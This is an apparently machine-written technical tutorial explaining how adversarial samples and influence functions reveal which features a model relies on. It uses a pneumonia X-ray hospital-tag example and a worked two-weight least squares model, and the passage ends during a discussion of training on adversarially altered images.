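# Adversarial Samples and Influence Functions as Ways to Find Which Features a Model Relies On

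## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Adversarial samples and influence functions are two tools for finding which properties of its input a machine-learning model uses. An adversarial sample is an input deliberately changed to see whether the model's output changes. An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Researchers need such tools because a model can give accurate answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. A network that reads chest X-rays may raise its estimate of the chance of pneumonia when the image contains a tag identifying the hospital, and it will score well in testing as long as the test images come from the same hospitals.

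### How a hospital tag gets into a model

A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray, and returns an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used a network with 6,963,081 parameters on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters using training examples, which in this case are X-rays labeled by whether the radiologist's report indicated pneumonia.

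The algorithm uses a loss to measure how wrong the model is. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a patient has pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples by using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the gradient and repeats the process many times. The gradient of the output with respect to the input measures how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Training doesn't use this input gradient to adjust the parameters, but several methods for inspecting a finished model depend on it.

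A feature is any property of an input that a model could use. It may be a single pixel or word, or a pattern such as the number of words that two sentences share. If a feature helps to predict the labels, parameters that respond to it will tend to lower the loss, whether it is a feature of the lungs or of the hospital.

In the data Zech and colleagues used, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped a great deal in predicting pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and these tokens often differed between sites, so a network could use them to identify the hospital. The study measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient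 without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. It reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, which suggests that a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart.

### Three claims about one feature

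The claim that the network "uses" the tag needs different evidence depending on whether it means that the tag affects the output for one patient, that the tag affects outputs generally, or that the network learned to respond to the tag from certain training examples.

Suppose the network gives a patient a probability of 0.62, and painting over the tag lowers it to 0.35. The output is then sensitive to the tag on that X-ray. We can infer little from this about the next patient, whose lungs may look so badly infected that the output stays at 0.97 with or without a tag. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to explain search engines, uses "local" for explanations that cover a single instance and "global" for those that draw no distinction between instances, so sensitivity on one X-ray is a local finding.

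A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, while the rest of the input stays the same, changes the model's outputs across many inputs. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance by adding the tag to inputs that lack it and that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag. They then calculate the fraction of these inputs that the model switches to that class. In their experiments, they planted the tag in the training data themselves so that they would know the correct answer. They called a model "spurious" if the fraction exceeded 0.85 and "normal" if it stayed below 0.1. Reliance comes in degrees, so a model can fall between these thresholds. The score also counts only changes of class, so it would miss a tag that reliably raised the probability of the associated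 class from 0.05 to 0.40 without changing the predicted class.

A claim that a model relies on a feature has to name the feature carefully. The pneumonia study does not prove that the network relied on the metal token, because the heat maps that picked out the token came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. Even that network could identify the hospital without the token. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest differences in image processing or compression as possible cues. Similarly, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that models still picked up features specific to the source of the data after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and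 eliminated several known artefacts. Because the token and the hospital are different features, a test that removes the token can come out negative for a model that relies heavily on the hospital.

The claim about origin concerns the training data, and Zech and colleagues tested a version of it at the level of whole hospitals. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The tokens and scanners were the same in both cases, so the association between hospital and label in the training data is by far the most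 likely cause of the difference. This is good evidence about the training data as a whole, but it does not identify which X-rays did most to create the reliance.

Evidence about origin is also incomplete, because it can identify an influential training example without showing which feature of that example mattered. Suppose that one Mount Sinai X-ray had a large effect on the output for a new patient. That effect could have come through the token in the X-ray, the lungs, or the marks of a particular scanner.

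### Which features should not matter

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Anyone can check by counting whether a feature predicts the label, but whether it properly bears on the task is a judgement that neither input edits nor influence functions can supply. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they leave that decision to each analyst and each use. Adebayo and colleagues likewise hold that ruling a signal spurious ultimately takes expertise in the field.

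The hospital tag is an easy case, since no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it. Veitch and colleagues give a harder example, a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review "helpful". Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. Whether this is a fault depends on why sentiment is related to votes. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, so sentiment has some bearing on the votes. Or books may attract both warmer reviews and more generous voters than other products do, so sentiment only indicates the type of product. The edit gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

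Accuracy on data from elsewhere doesn't show which feature a model relies on either. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Tubes often appear in X-rays labeled positive, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a network could do well at every hospital where doctors use tubes and still miss an emergency patient who has a collapsed lung but no tube yet. The tube is a poor feature because the hospital needs to find untreated patients, though it might be good enough for a researcher counting treated cases in an archive.

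Once the analyst has named a variable that should not affect the output, such as the hospital, Veitch and colleagues can turn that judgement into an exact requirement. A model is "counterfactually invariant" to the variable if it gives the same output for the actual input and for the input that would have existed under any other value of the variable, all else equal. But nobody observes that other input. If a patient was X-rayed at one hospital, an edited copy of the X-ray only approximates the image that another hospital would have made.

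### Changing the input or changing the training data

The answer to a counterfactual question about a model's output depends on what is changed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to the attention of many machine-learning researchers. According to its introduction, earlier work explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction, for instance by perturbing the test input and watching the prediction change. Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model came from, so they asked what would happen if a given training example were removed or its values changed slightly.

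An adversarial sample for the pneumonia network changes the patient's X-ray and keeps all 6,963,081 parameters fixed, so it shows what the network would output if the tag were gone. This tests the model that a hospital might install. An influence function instead estimates what the output for the original X-ray would be if training had given less weight to a certain Mount Sinai image. That training would have produced different parameters, so the estimate describes a model that nobody has trained.

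Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly by removing the example, training the model again and comparing the outputs. This takes one full training run per example, and the two hospitals in the pneumonia study together supplied more than 100,000 training X-rays. Koh and Liang therefore estimate the result from the existing model, by calculating how the parameters would shift if one example received an infinitesimal amount of extra weight. The resulting estimate for one training example and one output is that example's influence score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that leaving out one example at a time overlooks interactions between examples. If the model can learn the same association from thousands of X-rays with a hospital tag, for instance, removing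 any one of them may change almost nothing.

The idea is much older than neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimator to study robustness, or how far small departures from the assumed model can move an estimate. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured a data point's influence by how far deleting it moves the fitted coefficients. In sixteen years of employment figures, the most influential year was not the one the regression fitted worst. Koh and Liang take their formula for how giving a training point extra weight changes the parameters from Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

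### Adversarial searches, controlled edits and saliency maps

Adversarial search is one of two ways researchers make adversarial samples. A program looks for a small change to an input that alters the model's output. The usual purpose is to fool the model, but Anand and colleagues argue that the result can also serve as an explanation, because it shows which features have to change, and by how much, to change the prediction. Because the program chooses the change, the search can find a weakness that nobody suspected. However, the change may be a faint pattern with no name, spread over thousands of pixels, and a person then has to work out whether it corresponds to any feature that matters to the task.

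In a controlled edit, the experimenter chooses a feature in advance, such as the tag, changes it, and tries to leave everything else alone. The original and the edited version form a minal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a program that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change the rating. Repeating such an edit over many inputs directly tests whether the model relies on the feature. However, this method can only test features that somebody has thought of, and clean edits are hard to make. Painting a black rectangle over a tag removes the tag but also introduces a new feature, the rectangle. Veitch and colleagues note that it is difficult to change the sentiment of a whole document automatically in a general way.

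A saliency map is a picture of one input in which each part has a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. The simplest version uses the input gradient. Zhang and colleagues explain that this gives the sensitivity to small changes in all pixels after one or a few passes through the network, whereas perturbing the pixels one by one would take at least one run per pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 50,000 runs. But the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and removing a tag is a large change. If the network is already almost certain of pneumonia, slightly dimming the tag may not change the output, in which case the map will show little there even though removing the tag would lower the output.

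Some maps are made from edits. Occlusion, for example, builds its map by covering parts of the image with grey squares and recording how the prediction changes. But where the squares go depends on the layout of the image rather than on a hypothesis about the tag, and the map still describes a single X-ray. A bright patch over the tag gives an experimenter a feature to test. To establish that the model relies on the tag, the experimenter still has to change it on many X-rays and record the outputs.

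## What each method computes, with a worked example

We can work through both methods by hand on a model with two parameters. Suppose a hospital predicts pneumonia from two numbers per X-ray. "Content" is 1 if the lungs show signs of pneumonia, −1 if they look clear, and 0 if the image is too poor to judge. "Tag" is 1 if the token in the corner of the image indicates a hospital with many pneumonia cases, −1 if it indicates a hospital with few, and 0 if there is no token. Each input is a pair (content, tag), and its label is 1 for pneumonia or −1 for no pneumonia.

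The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁ × content + w₂ × tag

The model has no constant term (intercept), so the input (0, 0) always gets an output of 0. The sign of the output is the prediction. The loss on one example is half the squared difference between output and label, ½(f(x) − y)², and training picks the weights that minimize the total loss over all the examples, a method called least squares.

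There are five training examples: (1, 1) with label 1, (−1, −1) with label −1, (0, 1) with label 1, a second copy of (0, 1) with label 1, and (1, 0) with label 1. At the minimum, the slope of the total loss with respect to each weight is zero, which gives two equations:

3w₁ + 2w₂ = 3

2w₁ + 4w₂ = 4

On the left, 3 is the sum of the squared content values, 4 is the sum of the squared tag values, and 2 is the sum of content times tag. The right-hand sides are the sums of content times label and tag times label. The solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.75, so the model gives more weight to the tag than to the lungs.

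| Training example | Label | Output | Error (output − label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1), second copy | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A new patient has clear lungs and a tag from the hospital with many cases, so the input is (−1, 1) and the true label is −1. The content contributes −0.5 to the output and the tag contributes 0.75. The total is 0.25, so the model wrongly predicts pneumonia.

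You can see this model's reliance on the tag in its weights. A network with millions of parameters has no single weight for the tag, so researchers have to find the reliance without reading the weights.

### Changing the test input

The effect of an edit is the difference between two outputs of the same model, where x is the original input and x′ the edited one:

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Setting the new patient's tag to 0 gives the input (−1, 0) and the output −0.5. The effect is −0.75, and the prediction becomes correct. Nothing else changed, so the tag accounts for the whole difference. But the size of the effect depends on what replaces the tag. Swapping in the other hospital's token gives the input (−1, −1), an output of −1.25 and an effect of −1.5.

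A test that counts only changes of class, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, can miss the tag's effect. For a patient with (1, 1), erasing the tag lowers the output by the same 0.75, from 1.25 to 0.5, but the prediction is still pneumonia. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a paper about language models, defines a piece of information as influential if withholding it, while keeping everything else, changes the answer. As the paper points out, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence under this definition. Because language models may answer the same question differently each time, the experimenters sample four answers, rather than one, with each piece of information withheld.

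In the two-weight model, erasing a tag of 1 lowers the output by 0.75 for every patient who has one. A single edit is therefore enough to show that the model relies on the tag in general, which would not be true for a neural network.

The input gradient gives an approximation for small edits:

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ (gradient of f at x) · (x′ − x)

The dot means multiplying each feature's slope by the change in that feature and adding the products. For the two-weight model, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.75 at every input, so the approximation is exact for edits of any size. In a neural network, the slopes change as the input changes, so the approximation gets worse as the edit gets larger.

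### The worst small change

An adversarial search can use the same gradient to choose an edit. Suppose each feature can move up or down by at most e, and the goal is to raise the output as much as possible. Moving a feature with slope 0.75 up by e adds 0.75e, and moving a feature with slope −0.3 down by e adds 0.3e. So each feature moves by e in the direction of its slope's sign, and the output rises by e times the sum of the absolute slopes. To lower the output as much as possible, each feature moves the opposite way.

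Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, apply this rule to the loss instead of the output, and call it the "fast gradient sign method". If J is the loss for an input x with the correct label, the change is

e × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

This is the most damaging change within the limit for logistic regression, a linear model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For a neural network, it is the change within the limit that most increases a straight-line approximation of the loss.

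For the new patient, both slopes are positive, so the search lowers both features by e. The output falls by e × (0.5 + 0.75) = 1.25e. It reaches 0 when e is 0.2, at the input (−1.2, 0.8), and any larger e makes the prediction correct.

This shows that the prediction is fragile but doesn't isolate the tag, because the method moves every feature with a non-zero slope by the full e, however small the slope. Here, both features moved by 0.2. To find that the tag accounts for 0.15 of the fall and the content for 0.10, a researcher has to go back to the slopes or move one feature at a time. Bringing the output to 0 would take a change of 0.33 in the tag alone or 0.5 in the content alone.

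The problem gets worse with more features. With one feature per pixel, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 features. If every pixel has a slope of the same size m, the search can change the output by 50,176em, even though no single pixel changes it by more than em. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the output by only 224em (224 is the square root of 50,176), because most of the pixels' effects cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this accumulation of tiny, nearly linear effects is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial search.

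*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against that explanation. It followed networks' outputs along straight lines through the input space and found considerably more non-linearity in the direction of the gradient's signs than in random directions. The search can still succeed in such a network, but e times the sum of the absolute slopes may be a poor estimate of how far the output moves. The researcher should therefore run the network on the changed input and record the output.

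None of these calculations uses the training data once the weights exist. Two hospitals with quite different archives could end up with models that have the same two weights, 0.5 and 0.75, and every edit would have the same effect on both models. Erasing the tag measures how much the model uses it but doesn't explain why.

### Deriving the influence formula

An influence function starts from the fact that the gradients of the training examples' losses sum to zero at the fitted weights. Let L be the total training loss, and let g be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights. If the gradients didn't sum to zero, some small step would lower L, so the weights would not be at the minimum. For least squares, g is the example's error times its input. Here, g is (0.25, 0.25) for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), (0, −0.25) for each copy of (0, 1), and (−0.5, 0) for (1, 0), and these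 add up to (0, 0).

Now give one training example, z, a little extra weight t. Training would then minimize the total loss plus t times the loss on z. Write w(t) for the parameters at the new minimum. The combined gradient must be zero there too:

gradient of L at w(t) + t × (gradient of z's loss at w(t)) = 0

This equation holds for every small t, so its left side is constant in t and has zero derivative with respect to t.

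Take the two terms separately. The gradient of L changes because w(t) moves. How fast it changes is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, times the speed at which the parameters move, dw/dt. The other term changes partly because t grows, which contributes g, and partly because z's own gradient changes as the parameters move. That last contribution carries a factor of t, so it disappears at t = 0. What remains is

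H × dw/dt + g = 0, so dw/dt = −H⁻¹g

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Removing the example means changing its weight by −1. If the parameters kept moving at the same rate all the way, removal would change them by H⁻¹g.

The last step goes from the parameters to the output. Let q be the gradient of the test output with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule,

predicted change in the test output on removal = q · H⁻¹g

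The online explainer *Influence functions* derives the formula by differentiating the zero-gradient condition. Koh and Liang instead expand the condition around the old parameters, drop the terms that shrink faster than t, and get the same formula.

Published scores may differ from this one in sign and scale. Koh and Liang score the effect of adding weight to a training example, so their scores have the opposite sign. They also average the training loss instead of summing it, which multiplies the scores by the number of training examples, and they usually score the change in the loss on the test input rather than the change in the output. For the new patient, the loss changes by 1.25 times the change in output, because the error is 0.25 − (−1) = 1.25.

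The formula includes the Hessian because the effect of the same g depends on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. If moving the parameters in some direction would quickly raise the loss on many other examples, removing z can't move the parameters far in that direction.

### Influence scores for the five examples

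For least squares, the Hessian is the matrix of coefficients in the two equations above, with rows (3, 2) and (2, 4). Its inverse has rows (0.5, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.375). The gradient q of the test output with respect to the weights is the test input, (−1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by q gives (−0.75, 0.625). Each example's score is the dot product of this vector with the example's gradient. A tag-only example, with input (0, 1), has gradient (0, −0.25), so its score is 0.625 × (−0.25), or about −0.156.

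The model is so small that leave-one-out retraining is easy, and the exact results can stand beside the predictions.

| Removed example | Predicted change in test output | Change after retraining | Weights after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of (0, 1) | −0.156 | −0.25 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | +0.375 | +0.75 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.031 | −0.05 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.031 | −0.05 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

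All the predictions have the right sign and come in the right order, but they are only 50% to 63% of the true size. The reason is that the derivation held the Hessian at its value for the full data. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, so the remaining examples resist less than the formula assumes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact relation for least squares:

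exact change = predicted change / (1 − h)

Here h is the example's leverage, the dot product of its input with H⁻¹ times its input. The leverage of (1, 0) is 0.5, so its true effect is twice the prediction. The other four examples each have a leverage of 0.375, so their true effects are 1.6 times the predictions. Hu and colleagues show that the example with the highest score may not be the one whose removal changes the output most, because leverage differs between examples.

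The error is large here partly because the data set is tiny. In least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so their average in this example is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. With two parameters and 100,000 patients, the average would be 0.00002 and the correction would hardly matter. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so this argument doesn't apply to them, and experiments are needed to find out how well the scores work there.

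The sign of a score matters as well as its size. The example with the largest absolute score is (1, 0), a patient with visible pneumonia and no tag. Its score is positive, so removing this patient would move the output even further from the correct −1. After retraining without this patient, the weight on the content is 0 and the model uses only the tag. A researcher who sorted the examples by size alone and blamed the top one for the error would pick the example that does most to limit the model's reliance on the tag.

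The two tag-only examples have the most negative scores, which means they do the most to produce the wrong prediction. No edit to the test input could reveal this. However, the scores don't identify the tag as the cause. The researcher has to work out what the two examples have in common with each other and with the new patient. The examples share a tag of 1, but they also share unreadable lungs and a label of 1, so someone might reasonably conclude that poor images caused the error. That explanation fails here because a content of 0 adds nothing to any of this model's outputs, but it could be much harder to rule out with real X-rays. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on the text used to train language models, warns that a training example may be influential for a query with some property because the two share a different feature that tends to occur alongside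 that property.

An example with the tag doesn't necessarily get a high score either. The example (1, 1) has the same tag as the new patient, but its score is only −0.031. Removing it would raise the weight on the content by 0.1 and the weight on the tag by 0.05. For the new patient, the content change lowers the output by 0.1, and the tag change raises it by 0.05, cancelling half of that drop.

### Altering a training example instead of removing it

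Koh and Liang also derive a version of the formula for a training example that changes instead of disappearing. Let z′ be the altered copy of z. The calculation moves weight t from z to z′, by adding t times the loss on z′ to the total and subtracting t times the loss on z. The steps are the same as before and give

dw/dt = −H⁻¹(g′ − g)

where g′ is the gradient of the loss on the altered example. Replacing z completely means t = 1. The predicted change in the test output is therefore −q · H⁻¹(g′ − g). Koh and Liang stress that the alteration itself need not be small, because t moves smoothly from 0 to 1 even when z and z′ are far apart. The formula can therefore handle a changed word or a reversed label.

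This version lets a researcher estimate the effect of a specific feature of the training data. For example, erasing the tag from (1, 1), the patient with visible pneumonia and a tag, gives (1, 0). The predicted change in the new patient's output is −0.406. Retraining gives weights of 0.75 and 0.75, and an actual change of −0.25. Erasing the tag has five times the effect of removing the whole example, because the altered example is a second case of pneumonia that the model can only fit by using the content. Here the prediction is too large, so influence functions don't always underestimate the change.

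For small alterations, Koh and Liang simplify further by calculating a slope, which estimates how fast the test loss changes as each feature of the training example changes. They suggest that this can help identify the features of a training example that are most responsible for a prediction. The slope can be misleading about larger changes, as the same calculation for the output shows. For one of the tag-only examples, the slope of the new patient's output with respect to the training tag is −0.3125, so fading that tag slightly should raise the output. Retraining with the tag at 0.8 instead of 1 does raise it, from 0.25 to about 0.30, because the example still has the label 1 and least squares fits it by putting more weight on the fainter tag. But erasing the tag completely lowers the output to 0. The formula for full replacement is better suited to estimating the effect of removing the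 tag. It correctly predicts a decrease, though its estimate of 0.156 is smaller than the actual 0.25.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss with second derivatives, a total loss that is strictly convex, and parameters at the exact minimum. A strictly convex loss curves upward in every direction, so it has only one minimum and its Hessian has an inverse. The five-example model meets all three conditions.

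It would not meet these conditions if the training data contained only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Content and tag would then always agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the data perfectly. Both rows of the Hessian would be (2, 2), so it would have no inverse. Weights of 1 and 0 would give the new patient an output of −1, and weights of 0 and 1 would give 1. The weights the hospital got would depend on the starting point and algorithm used in training, neither of which appears in the influence formula.

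A spurious feature that usually agrees with the proper one causes a milder form of the same problem. In the five-example model, the total loss curves least in roughly the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, with a curvature of 1.44 compared with 5.56 at right angles to it. The training data therefore constrain the sum of the two weights much better than the split between them, and the split determines the output for a patient whose lungs and tag disagree.

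Neural networks routinely break the assumptions. Their loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, and training usually stops before the minimum. Koh and Liang handle downward curvature with damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common refinement that replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and then adds damping so that the inverse always exists.

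A drawback of damping is that it changes the scores. With λ = 1, the score of each tag-only example shrinks from −0.156 to −0.094, although the model and the data are the same.

If training stops early, the training gradients do not add up to zero. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum the influence formula then gives approximately the effect of reweighting a training example and taking one step of Newton's method, which uses first and second derivatives to find a minimum, plus a constant that is the same for every example. The constant makes each score harder to interpret on its own but does not change the ranking of the examples. *Influence functions* also describes an alternative that measures a different quantity. It adds a penalty for moving away from the trained model, so that the trained model becomes the minimum of a new objective, and then estimates how removing an example would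 shift that minimum.

### Calculating the scores without inverting the Hessian

The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues has nearly seven million parameters, so the Hessian has about 48 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take more than 190 terabytes. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, for n training examples and p parameters.

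They avoid this by changing the order of the multiplication. The Hessian and the test gradient q are the same for every training example, so they calculate s = H⁻¹q once for each test output and then take the dot product of s with each training gradient. In the worked example, s was (−0.75, 0.625), and one multiplication by the inverse was enough for all five scores.

To find s, it helps to write the equation as Hs = q. Several methods can solve such an equation using only products of H with a vector, and a program can calculate these products without ever storing H. The Hessian times a vector v is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of the loss gradient with v. In the two-weight model, the loss gradient is (3w₁ + 2w₂ − 3, 2w₁ + 4w₂ − 4), and its dot product with (v₁, v₂) is

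v₁(3w₁ + 2w₂ − 3) + v₂(2w₁ + 4w₂ − 4)

Differentiating this with respect to w₁ gives 3v₁ + 2v₂, and with respect to w₂ gives 2v₁ + 4v₂. These are the two entries of the vector Hv.

Standard machine-learning software does the same thing for a network. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, attributes the method to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter and describes how a program computes the product by differentiating twice, once forward through the calculation and once backward. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes that computing one product takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to compute one gradient, typically five times.

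One way to solve for s is to start with a guess of (0, 0) and correct it repeatedly:

new s = old s + α(q − H × old s)

where α is a small step size. When s stops changing, Hs equals q. With α = 0.125, the guess for the worked example reaches (−0.644, 0.542) after 10 steps and (−0.748, 0.623) after 30, against a true value of (−0.75, 0.625). For large data sets, Koh and Liang estimate H in each step from a single training example that they draw at random, and average over several repetitions. They also tried conjugate gradients, a method that usually needs fewer steps but has to go through all the training data in each one.

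For large networks, the random version may need thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues point out that stopping too soon acts like extra damping and does the most harm in directions where the loss curves least. In the worked example, the score of a tag-only example after 10 steps is −0.136 instead of −0.156. Almost all of the difference lies in the low-curvature direction, which trades weight on the content against weight on the tag. An analyst looking for a spurious feature therefore has particular reason not to stop early.

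Another approach, EKFAC, approximates the curvature separately for each layer of the network, which makes computing the inverse practical for language models with billions of parameters. Its simplifications introduce an error that more computation cannot remove. Wang and colleagues used EKFAC to speed up the repeated corrections and needed only hundreds of steps. Whichever method computes s, identifying the most influential examples still requires the gradient of every candidate training example.

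### Removing both tag-only examples

A researcher who suspects that the model relies on the tag will want to know what happens when both tag-only examples are removed from training. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines a group's influence on a test output as the sum of its members' influences. For the two tag-only examples the sum is −0.3125, so the method predicts that removing both will lower the new patient's output from 0.25 to −0.0625.

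Retraining on the other three examples gives weights of 1 on the content and 0 on the tag. The output falls by 1.25 to −1, so the summed scores predicted only a quarter of the effect. The error in the weights is more serious. Applying the formula to the parameters predicts weights of 0.625 on the content and 0.5625 on the tag, so a researcher would expect the retrained model to rely on the tag almost as much as on the lungs, when it actually ignores the tag.

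The prediction fails because either copy can largely make up for the loss of the other. Removing one copy lowers the output from 0.25 to 0, and the remaining copy keeps the weight on the tag at 0.6. Removing the second copy lowers the output by a further 1. An influence score measures only the slope at the starting point, where both copies have full weight. If both lose weight together, the output falls at a rate of 0.3125 at first and 5 when they have almost no weight left, which is sixteen times as fast.

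Part of the shortfall arises because each example's individual score was already too small. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects this by estimating each removal with a Hessian that leaves out the removed example. For least squares, this means dividing each score by 1 − h. Each corrected score is −0.25, which is the exact effect of removing that example alone. The two scores sum to −0.5, but the true effect of removing both examples is −1.25. The remaining 0.75 comes from an interaction between the two examples, which adding their separate effects cannot capture.

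For identical copies the interaction has an exact formula. Hu and colleagues show that in least squares, removing all c copies of an example has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.375, this is 1.25 ÷ 0.25 = 5, and five times −0.25 is −1.25. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, which happens when there is almost nothing else in the data to determine the weight in question. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports the same pattern for training examples that are related but not identical: their total effect on a prediction is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

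Removing two examples together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Removing (1, 1) alone changes the output by −0.05, and removing one tag-only example changes it by −0.25. Removing both changes it by −0.25 rather than −0.30, so once the tag-only example is gone, removing (1, 1) makes no difference. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the summed influence of some groups has the opposite sign to a much more accurate estimate of the group's effect.

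That more accurate estimate is a single Newton step, which uses the same formula but recalculates the Hessian for the remaining examples. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that the step is exact for least squares. In the worked example, it gives weights of 1 and 0. But it needs a new inverse for every group, and the researcher has to know which group to try. An archive of 100,000 X-rays contains about five billion pairs. Summed scores are still popular largely because they avoid this search. The group of a given size with the largest predicted effect is the set of examples with the largest scores.

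Sometimes the scores are no help even in deciding where to start. Suppose the hospital had never recorded (1, 0) and had trained on the other four examples. Weights of 0 and 1 fit these four perfectly, so every error is zero, which makes every gradient and influence score zero too. These scores are correct for single removals, because removing any one of the four examples leaves the model unchanged. Yet this model relies entirely on the tag, and erasing the new patient's tag lowers the output from 1 to 0.

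## Experiments that search for a small change that alters the output

Suppose an adversarial search finds a faint pattern that, when added to one X-ray, changes a network's output from pneumonia to no pneumonia. The pattern may never occur in ordinary X-rays, so this result alone doesn't show what the network uses on unaltered images. Perhaps the network has learned a real regularity that is too faint for people to notice, and the search reversed it. In that case, the search has found a feature that the network relies on. Or perhaps the output varies erratically for images that fall between the training examples, and the search found one of these variations, which has nothing to do with pneumonia or with hospitals.

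### Training a new model on the altered images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for real regularities by training a new model on the altered images. They began with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and planes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and searched for a small change that made the classifier choose that class. They then labeled the altered photograph with the target class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a model from scratch on only these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

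The changes were tiny. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 by 32 pixels with three color values each), and the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly, would move each number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps that image files usually use.

If the search had found only weak spots in the first classifier, the new model would have learned patterns that don't occur in ordinary photographs and scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The table gives its actual accuracy on ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

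| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

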